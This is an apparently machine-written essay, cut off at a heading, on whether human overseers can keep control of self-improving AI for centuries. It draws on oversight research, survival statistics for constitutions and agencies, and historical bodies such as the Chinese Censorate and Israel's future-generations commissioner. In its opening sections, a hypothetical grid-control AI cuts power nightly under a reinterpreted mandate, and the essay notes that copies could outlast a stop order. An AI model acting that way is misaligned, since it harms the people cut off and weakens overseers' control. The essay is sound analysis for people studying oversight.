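# Can human institutions stay competent overseers of AI across centuries?

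## What overseeing AI for centuries would require

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system, judge what it does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and engineers usually think of oversight over short periods, such as a radiologist checking one scan or a safety officer reviewing a month of results. But some AI systems may keep running, through many replacements, for far longer than any official's career, and the people who watch them will have to hand the job on. Oversight then also involves a much older problem, that institutions lose staff, money, files and sometimes their purpose.

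Governments already make promises on this scale, perhaps without meaning to. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", a commitment with no end date (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### A power grid in 2267

Suppose that in 2027 a country's legislature puts an AI system in charge of its power grid. The system decides from minute to minute which power stations run, where current flows, and whom to cut off when there is too little. The legislature also sets up an office of sixty engineers and lawyers, with written duties to keep the supply reliable, keep prices fair, and protect hospitals first. The office may inspect the system, order changes to it, and shut it down. The arrangement works well. Every five years a new version replaces the old one, and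 each version does more of the work of designing the next. By 2267 the grid runs on the forty-eighth successor, and the people in the office were born two centuries after the legislature wrote their duties. One August the system begins cutting power to a rural district for several hours each night, explaining that this keeps the national supply reliable. The office has to decide whether the rules written in 2027 allow it.

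The office in this story is an *overseer*, a body with the duty and power to monitor an AI system, judge its conduct and correct or stop it. Its founding document is a *mandate*, the written statement of what an overseer must protect and what it may do. The line of grid systems is *persistent AI*, meaning an AI system, or a line of successors, that keeps operating with continuing goals, memory or authority for decades or longer. It is also *self-improving AI*, which does much of the work of designing, training and testing its own successors. An AI system can have either property without the other. Human engineers could design every version of a grid controller for a century, and an AI system could redesign itself many times in a year and then go out of use. Persistence mostly makes it harder for an overseer to retain what it has learned, while self-improvement mostly makes it harder to understand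 the system.

No grid operator has handed over this much. Many parts of the grid respond to disruptions without immediate human intervention, diverting power around a problem or triggering a protective device when current surges, according to *Generative artificial intelligence for the power grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR. So far, AI has been used for peripheral tasks. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, mentions maintenance priorities and demand forecasts. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* reports that California's grid operator, which balances supply and demand for 80 per cent of the state, chose to start its generative AI pilot with outage management. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time, Larson (2026) reports in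 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

Oversight has not kept up with even these modest uses. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to trace afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If a utility cannot reconstruct a decision a month after it was made, its successors will have little chance of doing so two centuries later.

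### What makes an overseer effective

People oversee AI to reduce risk, so oversight works when it puts someone in a position to reduce that risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from this premise in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and hold that a person is an effective overseer if and only if he or she meets all four.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace where everyone ignores the person's orders. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
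- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles all day, and finds the job so dull that attention drifts, has lost it.
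- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A racist who supervises a university's admissions system may have all the power and knowledge the job needs and use both to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off this list because it means roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the other conditions already include both. The omission is a little awkward for an institution that has to last. New recruits start without this knowledge and ability, so someone has to develop both again in every generation.

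The grid office would find it hard to maintain self-control. When a machine is right year after year, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad follows, they can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Sterz and colleagues, called "learned carelessness". Employers can partly counter this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving the people on duty stimulating tasks and real autonomy. It also suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although job design cannot keep out people with bad ones.

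Power and knowledge may also depend on each other. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. The experiment measured how people felt, not how well they would perform. Still, it suggests one way overseers could lose competence, since officials whose decisions change nothing have little reason to keep learning.

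Sterz and colleagues describe one person at one moment, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation with at least three layers of oversight. In the grid office, an operator who can override a single switching decision would provide real-time oversight. Engineers would provide systemic oversight by studying months of data and ordering a redesign, and lawyers would provide compliance oversight by enforcing the mandate. Gaube and colleagues also break oversight into steps, which shows where people need the ability to judge. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they have to notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the capability (permission, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues) and a feasible action.

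The office could fail to stop the nightly power cuts at any of these steps. The data might arrive late or in fragments. The pattern might go unnoticed among thousands of routine switching decisions. An engineer might notice it but take it for a sensible emergency measure. Or everyone might understand what was happening but have no response that the country could bear.

A stop button can work and still be too disruptive to press. Suppose no human has run the power grid by hand since 2060, so pressing the button would black out the country. Sterz and colleagues would probably call this a real but unattractive option, since they distinguish pseudo-options from costly choices such as halting a whole production line for no reason. Gaube and colleagues count cost and disruption as part of feasibility, which looks like the better test for persistent AI because dependence on a system can grow for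 decades while the button sits untouched.

Gaube and colleagues also rank what oversight can achieve, from least to most demanding: people take over when the AI fails, people catch its errors, or people and AI together do better than either would alone. This order may not hold over centuries. Taking over a national grid requires whole crews who practice regularly, whereas a few good auditors might still catch some errors from outside.

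Nobody has yet shown that human oversight of AI works reliably even in the short term, so an institution built for the long term would be trying to preserve an unproven practice. The evidence that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. Operators caught the machine's mistakes in some studies, but in others people accepted bad outputs or overrode good ones. The researchers also leave open how much effectiveness is enough, and they keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because a hospital and a factory need different things.

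Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during their use. Its list of measures includes understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. Sterz and colleagues find little in Article 14 about intentions, because the law deals with actions. The list also covers only the people currently on duty, not how they pass the job on to their successors.

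### What two centuries add

In 2267, nobody in the grid office has met a founder or anyone who met one. Careers last thirty years, so eight handovers separate the staff from the people who wrote the mandate. Most of the office's knowledge and authority has come down through those handovers.

The office itself had to survive, and most organisations do not last two centuries. Its authority had to survive too, so that the grid company and the government of the day still obey an order from a body that a long-dead legislature created. If they do not, the office has lost causal power, even if its mandate still promises it. Some of the staff must be able to understand both the forty-eighth system and the physical grid beneath it. To tell whether the nightly cuts are new, they must also be able to open the logs and design files of earlier versions and trust what they find.

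Finally, they must understand the mandate. In 2027 a "reliable" supply may have meant that nobody's lights go out. By 2267 engineers might use the word for a national average, and the cuts would then comply with the mandate even though its text hasn't changed. Good motives wouldn't prevent this, because officials can't deliberately protect what the founders meant without knowing what it was. Freezing the founders' meaning forever would cause the opposite problem, lock-in, where an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

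Even a small chance of loss at each handover adds up over centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that survival, authority, expertise, records and understanding each come through a handover intact with probability 0.99, and that failures are independent and never repaired. Eight handovers by 2267 would give these five things forty chances to fail, and the probability that all five are still intact would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. With 0.95 in place of 0.99, it falls to about 13 per cent.

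Both simplifying assumptions are wrong in practice, and they skew the result in different directions. Failures tend to cluster, because an office that loses its budget soon loses its experts and archivists too. For the same odds at each handover, clustering makes a history with no failures more likely than the calculation suggests, but it makes the bad cases much worse. People also repair losses by retraining staff, recovering files or amending laws. An overseer could therefore fail at many handovers and still be competent in 2267, provided someone noticed each loss while it could still be repaired.

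An institution's decline is hard to notice because the institution can lose nearly everything that made it useful and still keep its name. The Roman Senate kept meeting for centuries after emperors had taken most of its power. Likewise, the grid office could have a building, a budget and an annual report, and could approve every new system on schedule, while its staff sign test results they cannot interpret. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight symbolic. They warn that having overseers may create an illusion of control, and that individuals can then be blamed for failures they had no means of preventing. Such an office could even be worse than none, since a legislature that knew it had no overseer might look for another safeguard.

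So an overseer's age is little evidence of its quality. A list of directors would show that the office existed in every year since 2027, but not that it was competent. Someone would have to test that, for instance by planting a fault in a copy of the grid system and seeing whether the staff find it and can act. Gaube and colleagues caution that such testing is difficult even today, because nobody has settled how to turn legal requirements for oversight into measurable criteria.

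### How far history can guide

Nobody has overseen a modern AI system for the length of a career, let alone for centuries, so evidence about long-term oversight has to come from other institutions. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), for example, argues for a path to oversight that "comes from the past". However, the comparison between those institutions and AI oversight has serious gaps.

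Regulators have often known less than the people they regulated. But those people thought at roughly the same speed as their regulators, they aged and retired, and regulators could hire some of them. No past overseer had to supervise something that could outthink its entire staff. Sterz and colleagues point to a milder version of this problem that already exists, in which designers build many AI systems to outperform the human experts who end up supervising them.

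Unlike a reactor, a program can also be copied, so an order to stop one copy leaves any others running. A reactor doesn't redesign itself between inspections either, whereas the grid system helped redesign itself forty-eight times, and what the staff learned from one version may mislead them about the next. The nearest precedent may be the laboratories that guard dangerous viruses, which copy themselves and mutate but do not plan.

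The British government already worries about AI redesigning itself. The Prime Minister's Office describes a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

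History does provide evidence about the human side of oversight. Officials retire, budgets shrink, files decay and words change their meaning, whatever the officials oversee. Past failures should weigh more than past successes, because earlier institutions oversaw things slower and simpler than AI. If they repeatedly lost some ability even at that easier task, that is a reason to expect trouble with AI, while their keeping it would be much weaker evidence that overseers of AI could do the same. Past failures still don't settle the matter, because the office of 2267 may have AI tools to keep its records, train its recruits and check the grid system's work. No past inspectorate had anything comparable, though the office would have to oversee those tools as well.

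## How long institutions last

Survival is the easiest to measure of the things a long-lived overseer needs, because researchers have recorded the beginnings and ends of hundreds of states, constitutions and government agencies, and of thousands of companies. They analyse these records with methods demographers use to study human deaths.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

For a large group of institutions, each followed from its founding, the *survival curve*, S(t), gives the share that still exist after t years. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the chance that an institution ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. The survival curve can be nearly flat while the hazard rate is high, because few institutions are left to end. Similarly, few people die at 110 because few live that long, but a person of that age runs a very high risk of dying within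 the year.

Over a short time dt, the survivors lose a fraction h(t)dt of their number, so dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Solving this equation gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The integral adds up the risk an institution has faced since its founding. A decade at 10 per cent a year therefore eliminates the same share of institutions as a century at 1 per cent, and about 37 per cent of the group survives in either case.

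If the hazard h is constant, the formula simplifies to S(t) = exp(−ht), as in radioactive decay, and half the institutions are gone after 0.693/h years. If this half-life is 19 years, roughly the figure for national constitutions, the hazard is about 3.6 per cent a year, and only about 2 institutions in 100,000 remain after 300 years. For an institution to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, its hazard would have to be about a hundred times lower, at 0.035 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of nearly 2,000 years.

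Real risks change with age. The Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), is a simple formula that allows for this. Its hazard is h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹, where λ stretches the curve along the time axis and k sets its shape. In the table below, the half-life stays at 19 years and only k changes.

| Shape | Risk as institutions age | Share left after 50 years | Share left after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
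| k = 0.5 | falls | 32% | 6% |
| k = 1 | stays constant | 16% | 0.002% |
| k = 1.5 | rises | 5% | practically none |

Knowing the half-life is therefore little help over three centuries. Anyone planning a long-lived overseer also needs to know whether an institution's risk of failing rises or falls with age.

### National constitutions since 1789

Of the institutions that researchers have counted, a national constitution most resembles an overseer's mandate, because its writers expect later generations to follow its rules. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) set out to trace every constitution in every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They found 792. Governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

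This count depends on the distinction between amending a constitution and replacing it. Elkins and colleagues call a change an amendment if the people making it followed the constitution's own procedure, and a replacement if they did not. The United States Constitution was a replacement because its framers ignored the procedure for amending the Articles of Confederation. This definition usually reflects how much the text changed. Across 92 features of the text, a new constitution correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, and an amended one at 0.98. There are exceptions, however. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and announced a new constitution.

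By one estimate, half of all constitutions had ended by the age of 18, only 19 per cent lasted to 50, and about 7 per cent lasted less than two years. Two years later, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, put the median slightly higher, at 19 years. The average lifespan ranges from 10.2 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. It has fallen over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

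A constitution's risk of ending changes with its age, but the exact pattern is uncertain. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaks twice, at about ten and thirty-five years. In the book, according to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), it peaks once, at 27 per 1,000 a year at age fifteen, and declines to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These levels look too low, because an annual risk that never exceeded 27 per 1,000 would put the median lifespan above 25 years, so the extract is probably more reliable on how the risk changes with age than on how high it is.

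Elkins and colleagues concluded in 2007 that a constitution's risk of ending mostly falls with age, and they used a Weibull curve for their main analysis. The fall is modest. A Weibull curve drawn through their figures for ages 18 and 50 has a shape parameter (k) of about 0.86 and leaves roughly 5 constitutions in 10,000 after 300 years. That is many more than the 2 in 100,000 that would survive under a constant risk, but still far too few for anyone to rely on a single constitution lasting that long.

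### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues trace most of these endings to a choice by the ruler. In their model, a ruler who wants more power compares the benefits of obeying the constitution with those of breaking its limits. A war or an economic crisis can make breaking them more attractive, though ambition is sometimes enough. The ruler can then amend the constitution, obtain a favourable interpretation of it, replace it or suspend it. Only replacement or suspension counts as the end of the constitution.

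Whichever route the ruler takes, the people who might enforce the constitution must then punish the ruler or give in. They may be ordinary citizens but are more likely members of the elite. Each of them does best if everyone resists together and worst by resisting alone, so they give in when they are unsure whether the others will resist. A written text can help them coordinate because it defines what counts as a violation. The model predicts that crises endanger constitutions, while public legitimacy and easy amendment protect them.

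Presidential term limits show how a constitution that constrains leaders can be replaced, amended or upheld. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Decades later, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia loosened their term limits by amendment, and the constitutions survived. In Mexico, no president has managed to breach the one-term limit in the constitution of 1917.

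The data fit much of the model. With other factors held equal, a coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution will be replaced, and defeat in war raises it by about half. Giving a court the power to review laws against the constitution cuts the risk by more than 40 per cent. Approval by the public or an elected convention lowers it only in democracies, presumably because a referendum under a dictator confers little legitimacy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, long, detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones.

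A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of reaching its fiftieth year, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend.

Researchers cannot observe ease of amendment directly, and counting amendments is not a reliable measure because the pressures that lead a country to amend its constitution can also lead it to write a new one. Elkins and colleagues used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, to predict whether a country amended its constitution in a given year. They included the amendment rules, such as how many bodies must agree and what majority the legislature needs, along with the other factors from their main analysis. They then set everything except the rules to its average value to estimate how often an average country would amend its constitution under each set of rules. "Easy" and "hard" mean one standard deviation above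 and below the mean of this estimate.

The gap between 70 and 13 per cent is less certain than it looks, because Elkins and colleagues did not adjust their margins of error for having estimated one of their main variables. Countries with calm politics may also be more likely to choose flexible rules, in which case the rules explain less of the gap.

Norway has one of the oldest constitutions in force, and Ginsburg and Melton presented it as a model, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival*. Norwegian legislators propose an amendment after one general election and vote on it after the next, and passing it takes a two-thirds majority. They have passed 316 amendments since 1814. The United States Constitution is older, but Ginsburg and Melton call it an outlier because a small group wrote it, it has little detail and it is very hard to change. Norway's foreign ministry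 funded the programme that published their paper.

These figures don't show that flexibility can weaken an overseer. The Latin American constitutions survived because their limits on presidents were relaxed. If a grid company could persuade each new legislature to weaken the office's mandate a little, the mandate might last for centuries while protecting less and less. Norway's rule offers some defence, since a company would have to keep its influence through an election.

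### States that grow more fragile

The risk that a premodern state would end followed a different pattern, rising over the state's first two centuries and then levelling off, which allowed a few to persist for millennia. *The vulnerability of aging states*, published in 2023 by a team led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, reports this result from a survival analysis of 324 states across five millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years at the comparable stage of life. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, from Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, describes a similar pattern in Europe, the early Americas and China, where dynasties of the past two thousand years reached an upper limit of around 300 years.

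Conquest, coups and droughts brought down many of these states. But Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, argues that such events are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society. The researchers suggest environmental damage and growing inequality as possible causes of the decline. The survival curve shows the period over which a cause would have to act, but it can't identify the cause.

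Constitutions become less likely to fail as they age, while states become more likely to. Sorting could be one reason for the difference. If half of a thousand agencies have a 10 per cent chance of failing each year and the other half have a 1 per cent chance, the average starts at 5.5 per cent. After thirty years most of the weaker agencies have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.6 per cent, although no agency has become any safer. A falling failure rate is therefore weak evidence that age strengthens an institution.

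Sorting can only lower the average hazard, so it cannot explain a rise. The rise among states suggests that something in them did wear out, but it could also come from gaps in the record. A premodern state that lasted five years may have left little trace, and if historians have missed many of these, the data understate the risk to young states.

### Are government agencies immortal?

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in 1976 by comparing the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, and found that only 15 per cent of the earlier group had gone (recounted in Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010). That is a loss of about 0.3 per cent a year. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, an agency would need an annual risk about one-ninth as high.

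Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that it missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. It also covered only executive departments, whose agencies may last longer than independent commissions. Kaufman acknowledged a heavy bias towards continuity.

Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 per cent, as Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports; Lewis's figure of 62 per cent is apparently a slip. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the 251 endings give an average hazard of 3.8 per cent a year, about twelve times the rate in Kaufman's sample.

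Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, so in some of these cases staff carried on elsewhere with some of the same work. The risk of termination at any given time was about 67 per cent higher when the president's party was different from the one in office when the agency was founded. Agencies based on statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action.

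Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed most of the same agencies and found that the hazard of closure starts low, peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly. They explain this as learning by politicians. News about an agency is rare and usually bad, and closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence. If failures keep coming, closure eventually becomes worthwhile, but an agency that seldom fails may never reach that point. Neither a constant hazard nor a Weibull hazard fits this pattern, because neither can rise and then fall.

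Many of the 63 organisations that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration created between 1933 and 1936 also ended early. Boin and colleagues found that 54 per cent lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 still existed in 2007. If the early rate of loss had continued, probably no more than one would have been left. Features that founders chose, such as a basis in law, affected survival, but their influence changed as the organisations aged. Boin and colleagues conclude that the capacity to adapt matters as much as clever design.

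Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that a firm's risk of disappearing stayed roughly constant as it aged. The half-life was about ten years in every business sector. Here too, firms often disappeared without collapsing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8 per cent.

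Nobody could know how long companies still trading in 2009 would last. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. When Daepp and colleagues left them out, they estimated a half-life of only seven years, because the sample then contained only firms that had already disappeared. Counting each surviving firm as having lasted at least until 2009 raised the estimate to between ten and twelve years.

### The trouble with very old institutions

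Lists of famous old institutions have the reverse error because they include only survivors. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, has collected many examples. His *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions* describes a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 of them in Japan. The University of Bologna is almost a thousand years old, and some forty other universities are more than 500.

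These examples do show that companies can last a very long time. If every company faced the constant hazard that Daepp and colleagues estimated, a starting group of 100 million would probably have no survivors after 200 years. Some companies must therefore face far lower risks, and listed American corporations may be a poor guide to how long a small Japanese hotel will last. But even very old companies can fail. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the world's oldest company, went into liquidation in 2006 after more than 1,400 years.

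The lists cannot show how likely an institution is to last, or what makes it last, because they leave out the institutions that failed. Drawing conclusions from the survivors alone is called *survivorship bias*. Rose reports that 90 per cent of companies over 200 years old have 300 employees or fewer, and that in a group of 1,000 companies over 300 years old, 23 per cent are in the alcohol industry. These figures do not show that staying small or making alcohol helps a company last. Most companies of any age are small, and if a quarter of the companies founded three centuries ago made alcohol, the trade gave them no advantage.

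Rose suggests that universities last because they must win over a new class of students every year. That may be right, but the universities that closed also needed new students. To test the idea, a researcher would have to take every university founded before 1500, including the forgotten ones, and compare those that lasted with those that closed. A researcher would likewise have to compare the Catholic Church's long history with the histories of all the sects and churches that began in the same centuries.

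Most of nearly 700 large states and empires in *Cliopatria*, a database that goes back to 3400 BCE, lasted just a few centuries. This comparison leaves out any that survived for less than 50 years, so it makes states look longer-lived than they are. By contrast, Ginsburg and Melton's count of 14 constitutions out of 900 that reached the age of 100 makes long life look rarer than it is, because many of the others are too young to have had the chance.

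A fair comparison group for an AI overseer would include every body with similar duties and powers that governments founded in some past period. For the grid office, it might be all the inspectorates that European states set up in the nineteenth century to watch over railways, mines and steam boilers. Researchers would decide in advance what counted as an ending, then follow each inspectorate until it ended or to the present day. They would also have to record when an inspectorate lost its powers, even if it kept its name. Lewis's set of agencies comes closer to this standard than any list of ancient companies, but it covers only 52 years.

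### One office or a line of successors

These records give no good reason to expect a particular office to last 300 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, an office would need an average hazard of 0.035 per cent a year, and the average for American agencies was about a hundred times that. An office that got through its early years might do much better than the average, but it would still depend on the state around it, and hazards from separate causes add up. A state with an even chance of lasting 300 years has an average hazard of about 0.23 per cent a year, which is more than six times the target before adding any risk to the office itself.

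A government could aim instead for an unbroken succession of overseers. If offices end at a constant rate of 3.6 per cent a year, it would have to replace the overseer about eleven times in 300 years, on average. If each replacement succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the succession never breaks is exp(−10.9(1−p)). A 90 per cent chance requires p to be about 0.99.

That is a demanding standard, but legislators can prepare for an office to be replaced, which they cannot do for every war or revolution. They could name a successor body in advance and keep copies of the office's files with it. Lewis notes that when the US government terminates an agency, it usually transfers the functions to another one. But the new agency may not also receive the old one's powers, files and experienced staff, and oversight could then lose its continuity even if the official list of overseers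 shows no gap.

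## How an overseer keeps its authority

When the grid office of 2267 orders the grid company to end the nightly power cuts, the company will comply only if the office still exists in law, had enough money to investigate, and could get the company's data. The office's leaders must still owe their jobs to someone other than the company, and a court, a minister or the police must still be willing to act if the company refuses.

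### What an order rests on

An overseer gets its legal existence from a statute, a constitution or a decree. Legislators can repeal a statute, but repeal usually takes a public vote, so opponents often look for a less public way.

One way to weaken an overseer is to cut off its money. An overseer has *independent income* if neither the organisations it oversees nor their political allies can withhold its funds. It loses that independence when legislators cut its annual grant, freeze its fees while its work grows, or make it depend on payments from the companies it inspects.

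*Control over appointments and removals* matters because a new director can change what an office does even if its powers stay the same. A government can dismiss a stubborn director, choose a loyal one, or leave the post empty. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Its staff kept working while more than 3,500 appeals piled up.

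Delays and exceptions for national security or trade secrets tend to weaken an overseer's right to compel information. That right is also of little use to staff who no longer know what to ask for.

Few overseers have their own police, so they also need *other people's willingness to enforce their decisions*. This is the one part of an overseer's authority that a legislature cannot write into a statute. Judges, ministers and voters are as reluctant to enforce an overseer's decisions alone as they are to defend a constitution alone. If a company ignores one order without consequences, they all have reason to expect that it will get away with ignoring the next.

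### Dikes, taxes and elected boards

The Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drain land, are among the oldest public bodies still operating in Europe. Landowners began to organise in the twelfth century, when the mouth of the Old Rhine silted up. In 1255 Count William II of Holland commissioned the Rijnland board to coordinate flood protection, and it still manages the district's water. The Delfland board, which dates from 1289, also served as a court.

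Members of these boards oversaw their neighbours. A dike reeve toured the dikes with his men, and if they found a fault, they could stay free at the nearest house or inn until someone repaired the dike. Under a custom called spade law, a landowner who could no longer maintain his stretch of dike stuck a spade in it and left. Whoever pulled out the spade took over both the farm and the duty.

Water boards now raise nearly all their income from their own taxes, and residents elect most of their members every four years, so a national minister who dislikes a board's decision can't easily cut its funding or replace its members. Enforcement was also easier because a gap in one farmer's dike would flood everyone behind it, which gave the neighbours good reason to side with the dike reeve.

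The number of Dutch water boards has fallen from about 2,600 in 1950 to 21 today, mostly because of mergers. Noorderzijlvest, in the north, took its present form in 2000, but its predecessors' records go back to 1408. The boards have lasted through successors that inherited their territory, taxes and duties.

The authority of Dutch water boards did not guarantee good flood protection. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm broke through dikes in the south-west Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Government engineers had warned for years that many dikes were too low, but small water boards often lacked the money or expertise to raise them. The national government then built the largest sea defences itself.

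### Censors and their emperor

China's Censorate had almost none of these supports, yet it lasted, with interruptions and changes of name, from the Qin dynasty (221–207 BC) until the fall of the Qing in 1912. It inspected the rest of the government, heard complaints and impeached officials for misconduct. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) it answered directly to the emperor. Its investigating censors held a low rank but could accuse ministers far above them.

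The censors' authority came entirely from the emperor, who appointed them, paid them, gave them access to documents and decided whether to act on their accusations. They could be formidable when he wanted to discipline his officials, but they could do almost nothing when he or his favourites were the problem. Some dynasties invited criticism of the throne. Under the Song, a separate Remonstrance Bureau scrutinised imperial decisions, but it became important only after 1032, when Emperor Renzong gave it enough staff.

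In 1624 the censor Yang Lian accused Wei Zhongxian of twenty-four crimes. Wei was a eunuch who dominated the court of the young Tianqi emperor. Zuo Guangdou, another senior censor, supported Yang. Yang and Zuo died in prison the next year after torture. When Tianqi died in 1627, his successor removed Wei, who killed himself, and restored the dead censors' honour, although the formal powers of their office had not changed.

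Korea's Joseon dynasty copied the Chinese model, but its official critics could sometimes count on support from people other than the king. They tended to be young and of modest rank, with strong academic reputations and great prestige among the educated elite. King Yeonsangun closed two of their three offices early in the sixteenth century. In 1506 officials deposed him, and the new government restored the offices. He had also killed many of his officials, so the closures were hardly the only reason for the coup.

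### An office without money

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and first funded it for the 1974 fiscal year. The office analysed scientific questions for congressional committees but had no power to give orders. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Over two decades it produced about 750 studies, and other countries copied it.

Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Some of them considered the Office of Technology Assessment wasteful or hostile to their party. Congress ended its funding, and it closed in September 1995. Congress did not have to repeal the 1972 statute that created the office, and that statute is still in force. An office that depends on annual funding can close after its supporters lose a single budget vote, even if they won every earlier one.

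Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 despite its neutrality. Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that the office learned to avoid taking sides because it served members of both parties. This made its reports credible but left few members with a strong reason to fight for it. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, lost about a quarter of its budget in the same period but survived. It was much larger and steadily carried out investigations that members had requested.

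An institution's work can continue after it closes. When the Flemish Parliament abolished its technology institute in 2013, it moved the work and several employees to another research body.

### A post without a commissioner

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001 to judge how bills would affect people not yet born. The law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), seems to protect the post well. The commissioner had a five-year term and a separate line in the Knesset's budget. The Speaker could dismiss him, with a committee's consent, only for improper conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction. The commissioner could demand documents from any body the state auditor inspected, although a minister could withhold them on security grounds.

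Committees also had to give the commissioner reasonable time to prepare an opinion, so he could slow a bill down. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and the only commissioner, wrote that delaying bills risked "antagonism from all sides" and that he rarely did it, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017).

The weak point was the succession. The law called for a new appointment at least thirty days before the old term ended, "if at all possible", but the term ended on schedule even if no successor had been appointed. Only the Speaker could set up the committee that proposed candidates. In 2006 the Speaker, Dalia Itzik, thought the office cost too much and did not set up the committee.

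On 30 October 2006, days before Shoham's term ran out, the chairman of the governing coalition, Avigdor Yitzhaki, asked the Knesset's House Committee to fast-track a bill abolishing Shoham's post. The only reason he gave for haste, according to the committee's minutes (the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006)), was that the law would protect a new commissioner for a full term. Yitzhaki put the office's cost at five million shekels, while Shoham put it at 2.3 million for six posts, including his own. Another member, Shelly Yachimovich, objected that the Knesset was breaking its own law and said the trouble with the office was that it had no authority at all.

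According to *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), three earlier bills to abolish the post had stood little chance. When the new bill was introduced, the post was about to fall vacant, and it then stayed vacant for four years. In November 2010, Moshe Gafni, a sponsor of the bill, used the vacancy as an argument for abolition. He told the same committee that the Knesset was violating a law it had passed and should therefore repeal it (*פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2010).

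The Knesset abolished the post in 2010. Five members proposed restoring it in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). The bill offered a single seven-year term, but it left the Speaker to start each search and set no deadline, so a future Speaker could have kept the post vacant in the same way.

### When an overseer changes sides

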